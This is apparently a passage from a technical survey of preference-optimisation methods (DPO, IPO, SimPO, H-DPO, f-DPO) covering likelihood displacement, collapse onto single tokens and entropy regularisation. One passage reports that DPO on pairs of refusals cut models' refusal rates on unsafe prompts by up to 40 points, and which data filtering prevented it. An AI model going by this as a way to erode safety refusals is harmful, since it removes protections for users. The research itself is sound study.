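If each logit could be adjusted independently, training would always raise the probability of the chosen token at the position where the Australian answers diverge. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that in real models this probability often falls. They coined the term likelihood displacement for this, and call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

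Their simplest experiment trained a model with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement. Both responses were one token long. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
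| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The two responses had no later tokens to share, and there were no other training examples to interfere. Results were similar with IPO and with models that had received no supervised training beforehand.

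The explanation lies in how the network computes logits. It turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token has a vector W of its own, and its logit is the inner product of W and h. To widen the margin between "No" and "Never", training moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never. The logit of any other token z then changes in proportion to

W_z · (W_No − W_Never)

An invented example in two dimensions shows how "Yes" can gain probability. Suppose the token vectors are (1, 3) for "No", (0, 4) for "Never" and (1, −3) for "Yes". Subtracting the "Never" vector from the "No" vector gives (1, −1), and moving h by 0.5 times this difference changes the three logits by −1, −2 and +2 respectively. If the probabilities were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they become 0.45, 0.02 and 0.53. "No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, but "Yes" is more likely than either. Training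 also moves the token vectors, which helps the chosen token, so displacement occurs when the movement of h outweighs this effect.

Razin and colleagues dispute that squeezing is the full cause of displacement. They prove that in Ren and Sutherland's setting, where h is fixed and each response is one token, the chosen response can't become less likely, because the upward push on it counteracts the squeeze. The proof shows that an explanation based on the softmax alone is incomplete, but it doesn't rule out squeezing at later positions of longer responses, where the contexts differ.

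A toy experiment in *3D-Properties* supports this. A three-layer network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Eight of the responses appeared in the preference data and started with a probability of 0.12 each, leaving about 0.02 for each of the other two. Under DPO, the chosen responses became more likely and then less likely, while probability moved to the two unseen responses. These two had started as the least likely of the ten, so the probability did not just go to the most likely alternative.

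*3D-Properties* attributes the late fall to the loss's gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. But as the probability shrinks, the softmax also makes it less sensitive to its logit. These effects offset each other, so the size of the gradient with respect to the logit never exceeds the loss's weight.

#### Predicting which pairs cause it

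For responses of ordinary length, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden embeddings. With H_w and H_l as the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the two responses, the score is

H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A high score predicts that the chosen response will become less likely. Its formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, in which the chosen response loses probability when g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². The score takes much less computation because it needs only one pass of the model over the data and no gradients.

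To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then trained three models on subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The probability of the chosen responses fell more on subsets with higher scores and rose on the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict the fall, so the shared words in the sentiment experiment are only one source of the problem. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one.

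The most serious consequence appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, and labelled refusals as better. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so one refusal had to be the rejected response. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma refused 54.8 per cent of the training prompts, down from 80.5 per cent, and Llama refused 33.4 per cent, down from 74.4 per cent. Refusals fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

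Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised term on the chosen response also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

Squeezing from improbable responses does not easily explain the refusal result. The models had generated the rejected responses themselves, so these were not especially improbable, and Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to be milder in that case. Similarity between the preferred and rejected responses fits the evidence better.

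The theory applies to any convex loss on the margin that initially decreases as the margin grows. These losses include DPO, IPO, the family studied by Tang and colleagues, and the hinge part of SLiC-HF for pairs that start below the target margin. The experiments used DPO and, in several cases, IPO, so the prediction for the hinge loss is based only on theory.

### Rebalancing or damping the push on the rejected response

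If the two responses have different weights, d_w and d_l, the formulas for gradient entanglement show when training will raise the chosen response and lower the rejected one. For positive weights and a positive inner product, the condition is

g_w·g_l / ‖g_w‖² ≤ d_w / d_l ≤ ‖g_l‖² / g_w·g_l

In the earlier example with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the ratio has to be between 1.25 and 1.8. DPO and IPO always have a ratio of 1. Yuan and colleagues suggested setting the ratio to ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, which is 1.5 here and always satisfies the condition.

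Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Their method, reward calibration, keeps the original loss but rescales the gradients during training to move the ratio towards the band. Their analysis covers DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF. With Mistral 7B, they compare the likelihood curves of DPO with those of DIL-BCE, a loss that scores the two responses separately and so avoids most of the joint fall. They report that reward calibration improved the curves for several losses and model sizes, and benchmark scores in several settings.

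Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reduce the push only when the rejected response is already unlikely. They multiply its log-ratio in the loss by a gate:

gate = σ(50(s − 0.10))

Here s is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the rejected response. The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when s is 0.1 and 0.08 when s is 0.05. Gradients don't flow through the gate, so the model can't lower the loss by changing it. Because the gate also makes the measured margin smaller, DPO's weight declines more slowly and the push on the chosen response lasts longer. A second version of the gate uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities instead of their geometric mean.

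Mouiche and Bahi tested the gate with DPO, IPO and two DPO variants, but not with a hinge loss. Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed values, and DPO-Shift reduces the rejected term on the same schedule for every pair. The table shows changes in log-probability for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's data.

| Method | Margin | Chosen response | Unrelated responses |
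|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after supervised training on both responses | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| DPO with the gate | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Even without the gate, IPO nearly stopped the fall in the chosen response's log-probability. Its smaller margin does not fully explain this, because DPO after supervised training on both responses reached a similar margin, yet its chosen responses lost 12.2 nats. This result also weakens the case for that supervised training, which Ren and Sutherland propose as a remedy. Here it protected unrelated responses somewhat but did not help the chosen one. With the gate added, IPO's chosen responses gained 1.0 to 1.2 nats.

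The rejected response's log-probability still fell by about 7.3 nats under gated DPO, so the gate did not stop the model from learning the preference. Mouiche and Bahi also ran the method on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and language-model judges preferred the gated versions' answers.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser instead of the loss. It attributes squeezing in DPO to errors that grow quickly in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, and the paper shows that this slows the growth of those errors.

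### Better answers from less likely chosen responses

All these methods treat a fall in the chosen response's probability as something to prevent. There is a simple reason to expect some fall even when training goes well. If the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model, the average change in their log-probability is

E_{y∼π_ref}[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Any policy that differs from the reference model, even a better one, gives the reference model's own samples a lower log-probability on average than the reference model does. *MaPPO* (2025), which also reduces the downward pressure on the rejected response, repeats a version of this argument from earlier work and describes the fall under DPO as inevitable.

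A fall in the probability of chosen responses is normal with some training data but avoidable with other data, because these responses are a selected group and may come from outside the model being trained. In the refusal experiments, Razin and colleagues also trained on responses from a range of other models, with human labels, and the chosen responses became more likely.

Ren and Sutherland's comparisons show that a model's answers can improve even as the chosen responses become less likely. After four passes of DPO, their standard Qwen model won 67 per cent of comparisons with its supervised starting point when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge, and 64 per cent when Claude 3 Haiku was. They left out degenerate answers, such as those that repeat a phrase, which probably raised the DPO model's win rates. Shi and colleagues likewise found the highest win probabilities at intermediate likelihoods.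 Razin and colleagues accept that such displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where many answers are acceptable. In mathematics few answers are correct, so almost any displacement does harm.

How far the chosen response's likelihood falls matters too. In Ren and Sutherland's runs with supervised training on both responses, the model after four passes of DPO won 69 per cent of comparisons against the model after two when GPT-3.5 Turbo judged, and 55 per cent when Claude 3 Haiku did. It won 63 and 53 per cent against the model after six passes. None of these comparisons varied only the chosen response's likelihood, so they can't show how far it can fall without harm.

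## Collapse onto one token while ranking improves

In the experiments described so far, models could still write good answers after both responses in their training pairs had become much less likely. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026), however, describes runs in which models learned to rank unseen responses almost perfectly but repeated a single token when sampled.

### Near-perfect ranking and unusable text

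The main run trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses to a driving scene, ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. A response's score, s(x, y), is its average log-probability per token.

The loss trains the model to score the best response above the other three, the second above the remaining two, and the third above the fourth. It uses no reference model. With only two responses, it becomes a logistic loss on β[s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l)], which is SimPO without its target margin.

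After 504 steps, or three passes through the data, the model gave the best response the highest score in 99.5 per cent of 600 unseen lists. But 96 per cent of the texts it generated were degenerate, and almost all of those repeated "textt", a token with extremely low probability under the base model. Summed across positions in the rejected responses, "textt" had gained 89 per cent of the probability that other tokens had lost relative to the base model. Li and colleagues call such a token a vocabulary well.

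The squeezing effect moves probability towards tokens that are already likely, so it doesn't explain why probability collapsed onto the well tokens. In the base models, these tokens typically had log-probabilities 17 to 39 nats below that of the most likely token.

The team repeated the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed. Six collapsed within three passes through the data, and the other eight in runs three or six times as long. Twelve of the 14 put most of the released probability on one token. The other two cycled through forms of one word, "collision" or "crash". Of the three that did not collapse, the team trained only Llama-3.2-3B for six times as long.

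### A shift shared by both responses

Li and colleagues measured how far training had moved the hidden state h (the hidden embedding from which the model computes its logits) at each position of the rejected responses, then averaged this movement over positions and over 80 responses. The average is the common-mode offset, b. What remains at each position is the residual, r_t:

h_t − h_t^base = b + r_t

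Adding b to every hidden state changes a given token's logit by the same amount at every position. Suppose a rare token has a log-probability of −20 at every position, and the offset raises its logit by 25 and leaves the other logits alone. The softmax denominator grows by a factor of 1 + e^5, so every other token's log-probability falls by about 5.0 nats. The average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall by 5.0 nats, so the margin between them stays the same. If the rare token had started at −20.5 throughout the rejected response, that response's average would have fallen by 4.5 nats, and the margin would have shrunk by 0.5.

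The measured offsets behave much like this. In the main run, adding the offset to the base model lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses by 65.1 nats per token and that of the rejected responses by 65.2. Across four collapsing runs, both fell by 15 to 65 nats, while the margin typically changed by 0.2 to 2.7. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so it hardly changes as the offset grows.

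That explains why little limits the offset, but not why it grows. Supervised training on the chosen responses alone also produced a shared offset, about 60 per cent as long as the one in the main run, but it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the ranking loss determines the offset's direction. Raising the logit of one irrelevant token is an easy way to make rejected responses less likely, and because the network shares its parameters, the chosen responses shift too.

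### Isolating, hiding, adding and removing the offset

The offset b could still have been a by-product of the collapse, so the team tested its effect directly. Adding only b to the base model's hidden states made the well the most likely token at nearly every position in the rejected responses, while adding only the residuals rarely did.

They then removed the offset from part of the training loss by subtracting b from the hidden states before scoring the rejected responses. Gradients did not flow through the subtraction, so making the offset larger no longer lowered those scores. The offset stayed almost as long, but it pointed away from any single token, and no wells formed in the main setting. Quality still suffered on UltraFeedback, where a reward model scored the resulting model's answers above the base model's on only 20 per cent of prompts. A fuller method, which also penalises the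 offset's length or its largest effects on the logits, prevented wells in four base models at up to three times the base budget.

Adding the trained offset to an untouched base model made the well token dominate the output on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length did not have this effect. Removing the part of the offset that pointed at the well token made the model collapse onto a different token, so blocking one token does not fix the problem.

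Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the collapsed model's logits during generation cut the share of degenerate outputs from 100 per cent to zero on 60 prompts. The model then wrote normal text but still did not produce the answer format in the training data. Together, these tests are strong evidence that the offset causes the collapse.

A well forms only if the offset is large enough to overcome the base model's preferences. Li and colleagues define the dose as the logit advantage that the offset gives the well token, divided by the base gap, which is the base model's preference for its first choice over that token. Across 510 training snapshots, the well token was the top token at most positions only when the median dose was at least 1. A dose above 1 was not always enough, since Llama-3.2-3B reached 2.75 without collapsing.

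### How long each loss keeps pushing

To explain why some losses cause a well and others don't, Li and colleagues define a loss's demand as the margin per token beyond which it stops pushing the responses apart. A logistic loss never stops completely, so they use the point where the scaled margin reaches 5 and the push has fallen to about 1 per cent of its initial strength. For a response of |y| tokens, the demand is

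5/β with averaged log-probabilities

5/(β|y|) with summed log-probabilities

SimPO subtracts a target γ from the scaled margin, so its demand is (5 + γ)/β. The table shows results on UltraFeedback pairs, whose responses averaged 182 tokens. The base budget is again three passes through the data. The last column gives the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's.

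| Loss and starting model | Budget | Demand (nats per token) | Dose | Degenerate samples (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99 | 25 |
| The same with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99 | 26 |
| The same with a reference model | 3× | 42 | 4.53 | 99 | 17 |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7 | 7 |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B, all parameters trained | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80 | 7 |
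| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 1× | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 63 |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 3× | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0 | 34 |
| Standard DPO, Llama-2-7B | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3 | 68 |
| Standard DPO, Llama-2-7B | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1 | 66 |

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse. The reference model adds a fixed number to each pair's margin, so lowering both of the policy's scores equally still leaves the margin unchanged. A KL penalty on text generated by the policy would be very large for a model that keeps repeating a token to which the reference model assigns almost no probability. A reference model inside the margin therefore regularises much more weakly than the KL penalty it replaces.

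SimPO's low win rate on the base model has a different cause. At the base budget, probability spread to low-ranked tokens instead of collapsing onto one, and the samples became strings of unrelated words. Counts of repeated phrases did not detect this damage, and adding SimPO's offset alone to the base model did not reproduce it.

#### Whether demand is the whole explanation

Li and colleagues argue that summing log-probabilities protects DPO only by lowering its demand, but their sweep over β suggests that summing also helps in another way. They trained summed DPO with β as low as 0.0003, which by their formula is a demand of about 92 nats per token, yet the dose passed 1 only in runs with averaged log-probabilities. Weak gradients don't explain this, because averaging at β = 0.05 gives each token about the same weight as that summed run and did produce a well. Averaging at β = 10 has a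 demand of only 0.5, close to that of standard DPO, but the samples still degraded into unrelated words.

Differences in response length may be the missing factor. Suppose an offset lowers every token's log-probability by 0.5 nats, and the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one 150. The averaged margin doesn't change, but the summed margin falls by 25 nats. If the lengths are reversed, the summed margin rises by 25 nats. Because the loss is convex, these opposite changes raise its average over the two pairs, so summing would penalise the offset while averaging would not. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

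### How closely the runs resemble ordinary training

Most runs trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, and left the original parameters fixed. Training all of Llama-2-7B's parameters also led to collapse onto "textt", by step 250, so adapters are not the cause. The driving data are unusual, but a model trained with the per-token loss on UltraFeedback also collapsed, onto the ordinary token "Conf". The team repeated only the main settings with other random seeds, and those runs collapsed onto the same tokens.

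The loss and starting model limit the result more. Per-token ranking used a β of 0.12 on UltraFeedback, about a twentieth of the usual value for SimPO. Most runs started from base models, without the usual supervised fine-tuning. SimPO did not form a well when it started from a fine-tuned model, although nine passes through the data still made its answers worse. Text from standard DPO stayed intact even at three times the base budget, so the study is not evidence that ordinary DPO training is close to this kind of collapse.

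The study adds to the evidence that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to quality. Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked unseen responses better tended to have lower win rates (rank correlation −0.78). The runs used several losses, so the correlation partly reflects differences between losses and may not hold within any one loss.

A drop in top-10 mass, one of the warning signs that Shi and colleagues propose, could also fail to reveal a well, because the well token is itself among the ten most likely tokens and would keep that mass high. Top-10 entropy should fall sharply, but perhaps only once the well is forming. In seven of nine models, the well token was among the eight tokens that the offset raised most before the well token took over, in one case 1,200 steps before.

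### A prediction for IPO and the hinge loss

Li and colleagues did not train any model with IPO or a hinge loss. Both losses have an explicit target, so it is easy to calculate what meeting it requires. The table does this for 200-token responses, and the conclusions drawn from it are predictions rather than experimental results.

| Loss | Stopping margin (nats) | Demand if summed (nats per token) | Demand if averaged (nats per token) |
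|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 50 | 0.25 | 50 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 5 | 0.025 | 5 |
| IPO, τ = 0.01 | 50 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Hinge on the raw margin, δ = 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Hinge on ρ, β = 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 | 10 |

With summed log-probabilities, no demand in the table exceeds DPO's, so neither IPO nor the hinge loss should form a well in runs of the same length. The raw-margin hinge figure assumes that the pair starts with a margin of zero. A pair that starts at −49 has to move 50 nats, or 0.25 per token, to reach the target. IPO has no such starting deficit to make up, because ρ starts at zero for every pair.

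With averaged log-probabilities, the predicted outcome depends on how large a margin the loss demands. In the UltraFeedback runs on Llama-2, the median base gap was 17.5 nats, and averaged losses formed a well at the base budget when their demand exceeded that gap. Averaged IPO's demand exceeds it when τ is below about 0.029, so τ = 0.01 should lead to collapse and τ = 0.1 should not, at least in a short run. Demands of 1 to 10 nats are in the range where averaged losses damaged the text without forming a well. Once the target was reached, the hinge loss would stop increasing the margin and IPO would hold it in place, but neither would undo an offset that had already formed, because the offset barely affects the margin.

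These differences matter to anyone using standard software. With the averaged IPO loss in earlier Hugging Face documentation, switching from DPO to IPO at a setting of 0.1 would raise the demand from 0.25 to 5. The current Hugging Face trainer also offers length-normalised DPO, whose demand at β = 0.1 would be 50. That is higher than the 42 for the per-token loss under which the model collapsed even with a reference model.

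The hinge runs by Shi and colleagues averaged log-probabilities and required a margin of 1 nat per token. On this account, probability should have moved to many tokens instead of one, and the fall in top-10 mass on UltraFeedback fits that. But their models were already instruction-tuned, and their loss included an extra term on the chosen response. A shared offset would change that term. In Li and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs, adding a supervised term on the chosen response to the per-token loss raised the win rate from 25 to 64 per cent.

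Training Llama-2 on the same UltraFeedback pairs with averaged IPO, once at τ = 0.1 and once at τ = 0.01, would test the prediction directly. If both runs collapsed, or neither did, demand alone would not predict which losses cause collapse.

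## Changing the regulariser directly: entropy weights, other divergences and likelihood terms

Shi and colleagues changed the loss and the regulariser together, so their runs don't isolate whether regularisation affects the spread of probability. Several other methods keep DPO's logistic loss and change only the regulariser, which allows a cleaner test.

### Giving entropy its own weight

The KL penalty is the difference between two quantities:

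KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy. The cross-entropy, H(π, π_ref), is the average of −log π_ref over the policy's own responses, and it is large when the policy often produces text that is unlikely under the reference model. The penalty in RLHF therefore rewards entropy and discourages unlikely text with the same weight, β. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, separate the two. Their method, H-DPO, maximises

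E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] + αβH(π) − βH(π, π_ref)

All three terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into

αβ E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)/(αβ) + (1/α) log π_ref(y|x) − log π(y|x)]

By the same argument as for DPO, the optimum is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1/α) exp(r(x, y)/(αβ))

This is the DPO optimum raised to the power 1/α and rescaled. The table shows the effect on a one-token response with three possible tokens. The first token has a reward of 0.1, the others have 0, and β is 0.1.

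| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| α = 1 (DPO) | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| α = 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| α = 2 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.45 |

Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss:

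L = −log σ(αβ log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − β log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

The only change from DPO is that the policy's coefficient is αβ instead of β. With M_ref as the reference model's raw margin, the expression inside σ equals

β[αρ − (1 − α)M_ref]

When α is below 1, the second term makes training push harder on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly and less hard on the others. At α = 0.8, a pair with an M_ref of 50 needs 12.5 nats more of ρ than a pair with an M_ref of zero to reach the same loss. Training therefore exaggerates the reference model's preferences, which sharpens the distribution. An α above 1 has the opposite effect.

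As in DPO, a pair with a single label has no finite optimal margin for any α. The same change to IPO would give a finite raw margin of (M_ref + 1/β)/α on the common scale, but Omura and colleagues tried only the logistic loss.

### Entropy under H-DPO

Omura and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01 and three random seeds. To measure entropy, they sampled 25 responses to each of 200 test prompts at a temperature of 1 and used the log-probability of each response divided by its length. This estimate covers the whole vocabulary, so it avoids the rescaling problem of top-10 entropy. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap in wording, and lower values mean more variety. The last four columns are percentage scores on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and following instructions (IFEval).

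| α | Entropy | Self-BLEU | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.72 | 0.25 | | | | |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 0.29 | | | | |
| 1 (DPO) | 1.32 | 0.33 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 |
| 0.95 | 1.22 | 0.34 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.36 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 |

Entropy fell with each reduction in α. It was 30 per cent above DPO's at α = 1.2 and 26 per cent below at α = 0.8, with the same data, starting model and shape of loss. This is strong evidence that the regulariser can change entropy by itself. It doesn't show whether entropy rises and then falls during training, or where probability goes among tokens outside the top ten.

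The accuracy gains are less certain, because the GSM8K scores have standard errors of 1.2 to 2.3 points, about as large as the gains. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Anthropic's data, lowering α to 0.9 raised the IFEval score by about a point but reduced the HumanEval score from 2.7 to 0.6.

Changing α also changes the coefficient on the policy, so H-DPO at α = 0.9 resembles DPO with β reduced from 0.01 to 0.009. Omura and colleagues also ran DPO at β = 0.009. It scored 25.1 on GSM8K and 26.4 on HumanEval, below H-DPO on both, so a lower β does not explain H-DPO's accuracy gains. A 10 per cent cut in β also seems unlikely to account for a 16 per cent fall in entropy, but they don't report that run's entropy, so this can't be confirmed.

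Lower entropy at a temperature of 1 also doesn't necessarily reduce variety in use. On MMLU-Pro, models with a smaller α lost less accuracy as the sampling temperature rose, so they had higher entropy than DPO at equal accuracy.

### Using the entropy weight to restore variety

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, split the penalty in the same way but use it to flatten the distribution. They call the method Soft Preference Learning. Their α is the whole weight on entropy, so their ratio α/β is the α of H-DPO, and the figures below use the H-DPO notation. (A sign slips in their appendix derivation, but the final formula is correct.)

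They attribute the loss of diversity after preference training to the KL penalty. But the penalty contains an entropy bonus, so it is more accurate to say that a small β makes this bonus too weak to counter the reward. Raising β in ordinary DPO strengthens both the bonus and the pull towards the reference model. In the earlier example, where the reference model already matches people's 80 to 20 preference, DPO with β = 1 gives the first response a probability of 0.94. With β = 0.1 and α = 10, the entropy weight is again 1, but the optimal probability is 0.82, close to people's preferences.

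For longer responses, α acts on the probabilities of complete responses, while sampling temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose the DPO optimum starts with "Yes" 60 per cent of the time and always continues the same way, and otherwise starts with "Perhaps" and has ten equally likely continuations. Sampling at a temperature of 2 raises the share of "Perhaps" from 40 to 45 per cent. Setting α to 2 raises it to 72 per cent, because it flattens the distribution over all 11 complete responses. α also keeps those responses in the same order of probability, whereas token-by-token temperature can change the order.

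Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model on Anthropic's dialogue data with β = 0.1 and α from 1 to 11, then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three variety measures. In all nine pairings, raising α gave a better trade-off than raising DPO's sampling temperature. In six, it also beat sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens. Most responses made sense even at the highest α, whereas DPO's were nearly always incoherent at temperatures above 1.5.

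A second experiment tested whether more varied answers help a model solve mathematics problems when it has many attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems that a model answered correctly at least once.

| | Hard GSM8K, 128 attempts | Medium GSM8K, 128 attempts | Easy GSM8K, one attempt | Hard MATH, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.8 | 85.3 | 34.2 | 28.0 |
| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 54.1 | 80.2 | 26.4 | 30.6 |
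| DPO, temperature 1.2 | 21.7 | 63.9 | 15.6 | 21.3 |
| α = 1.1 | 58.3 | 81.1 | 24.3 | 29.2 |
| α = 1.2 | 43.1 | 74.4 | 21.9 | 31.9 |

A slightly higher α helped on hard problems but reduced accuracy on easier ones. On hard GSM8K problems, the benefit had disappeared by α = 1.2. The benefit also depended partly on the sampling method. With min-p sampling, which removes tokens much less likely than the top one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and the new method did best on hard MATH problems.

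Omura and colleagues found that an α below 1 helped on GSM8K, including with many attempts. Both results can be true, because they used a β ten times smaller, tried temperatures below 1, and didn't separate problems by difficulty. They also found that an α of 1.1 helped on coding problems with more than 100 attempts.

Slocum and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer letters A to D in their multiple-choice tests. These tests come close to measuring entropy, which the researchers did not report. DPO made the probabilities more overconfident than the starting model's. Raising α reversed this and eventually made calibration better than the starting model's, with accuracy similar to DPO's. Slocum and colleagues too used only the logistic loss.

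### Replacing the KL divergence

Another approach is to penalise distance from the reference model with a different formula. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, use f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π, π_ref) = E_{y∼π_ref}[f(u)], where u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

The function f is convex and equals zero at u = 1. Setting f(u) = u log u gives the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which this literature calls the reverse KL. Setting f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows without limit as the policy's probability of something the reference model produces approaches zero.

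Solving the penalised objective gives a reward of βf′(u) plus a constant. The constant depends only on the prompt if f′ is invertible and undefined at zero, which guarantees that the optimal policy gives every response some probability. It then cancels between the two responses, leaving the f-DPO loss:

L = −log σ(βf′(u_w) − βf′(u_l))

Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data with several divergences. Kim and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the same model size and data, and also measured the starting model. Each α-divergence has a parameter, written a here, which runs from 0 for the reverse KL to 1 for the forward KL. Accuracy in the table appears to be the share of pairs ranked correctly. For the win rates, GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the chosen responses. The two entropy columns use different scales, so they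 can't be compared.

| Penalty | f′(u), without constants | Accuracy, Wang (%) | Entropy, Wang | Win rate, Kim (%) | Entropy, Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | | 33.5 | 3.51 |
| Reverse KL (DPO) | log u | 67.2 | 12.25 | 48.5 | 2.80 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 66.8 | 12.31 | 52.0 | 2.72 |
| α-divergence, a = 0.1 | (1 − u^(−a))/a | | | 47.5 | 3.13 |
| α-divergence, a = 0.5 | (1 − u^(−a))/a | 61.7 | 12.90 | | |
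| Forward KL | −1/u | 54.3 | 13.01 | 34.5 | 3.35 |
| χ² | | | | 53.5 | 2.37 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of divergence trades accuracy against diversity. A simpler explanation for the forward KL result is that training barely changed the model. In the later study, its win rate was only one point above the starting model's, and it kept most of that model's entropy.

To see why from the formula, suppose β is 0.1 and the chosen response keeps its reference probability. For the expression inside σ to reach 1, the rejected response must become about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model with reverse KL, but only 11 times less likely with forward KL. Forward KL therefore stops training much sooner at the same β, so a fair comparison would have to tune β for each divergence.

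The α-divergence at 0.1 is better evidence of a real difference. Its win rate against the chosen responses was one point below DPO's, but entropy fell only about half as much as with DPO. The extra entropy still came with a lower win rate against the starting model's responses, at 64.0 per cent compared with 71.5 per cent for DPO.

A stronger penalty doesn't always preserve entropy. χ² regularisation produced the lowest entropy in the table, even though the survey by Liu and colleagues describes it as more aggressive than KL.

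Kim and colleagues also combined some of these penalties with their own scaled loss. These are the only runs covered here that vary the penalty and the shape of the loss separately.

| Penalty | Entropy, logistic loss | Entropy, scaled loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 2.80 | 3.01 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2.72 | 2.86 |
| Forward KL | 3.35 | 3.24 |

Changing the penalty changed entropy by up to 0.63 with the logistic loss and 0.38 with the scaled loss. Changing the loss changed it by 0.12 to 0.21, not always in the same direction. The penalty had the larger effect in this comparison, but that depends on which losses are compared, since the f-PO losses changed entropy by more than the scaled loss did. Neither study of f-DPO used a squared or hinge loss.

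### Holding up the likelihood of the chosen response

The entropy weight and the f-divergences change the penalty on the whole distribution. Other methods target likelihood displacement by adding a term for individual responses. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces ρ in the DPO loss with

ρ − λ max(0, −log u_w)

The extra term is zero while the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. When it is less likely, the loss pushes on the chosen response 1 + λ times as strongly as on the rejected one. Setting λ = 5 would distinguish between policies A and B in the example at the start. A's margin would remain 10, while B's would count as −10 because its chosen response lost 4 nats.

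Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, instead set a target for each response. Their loss is

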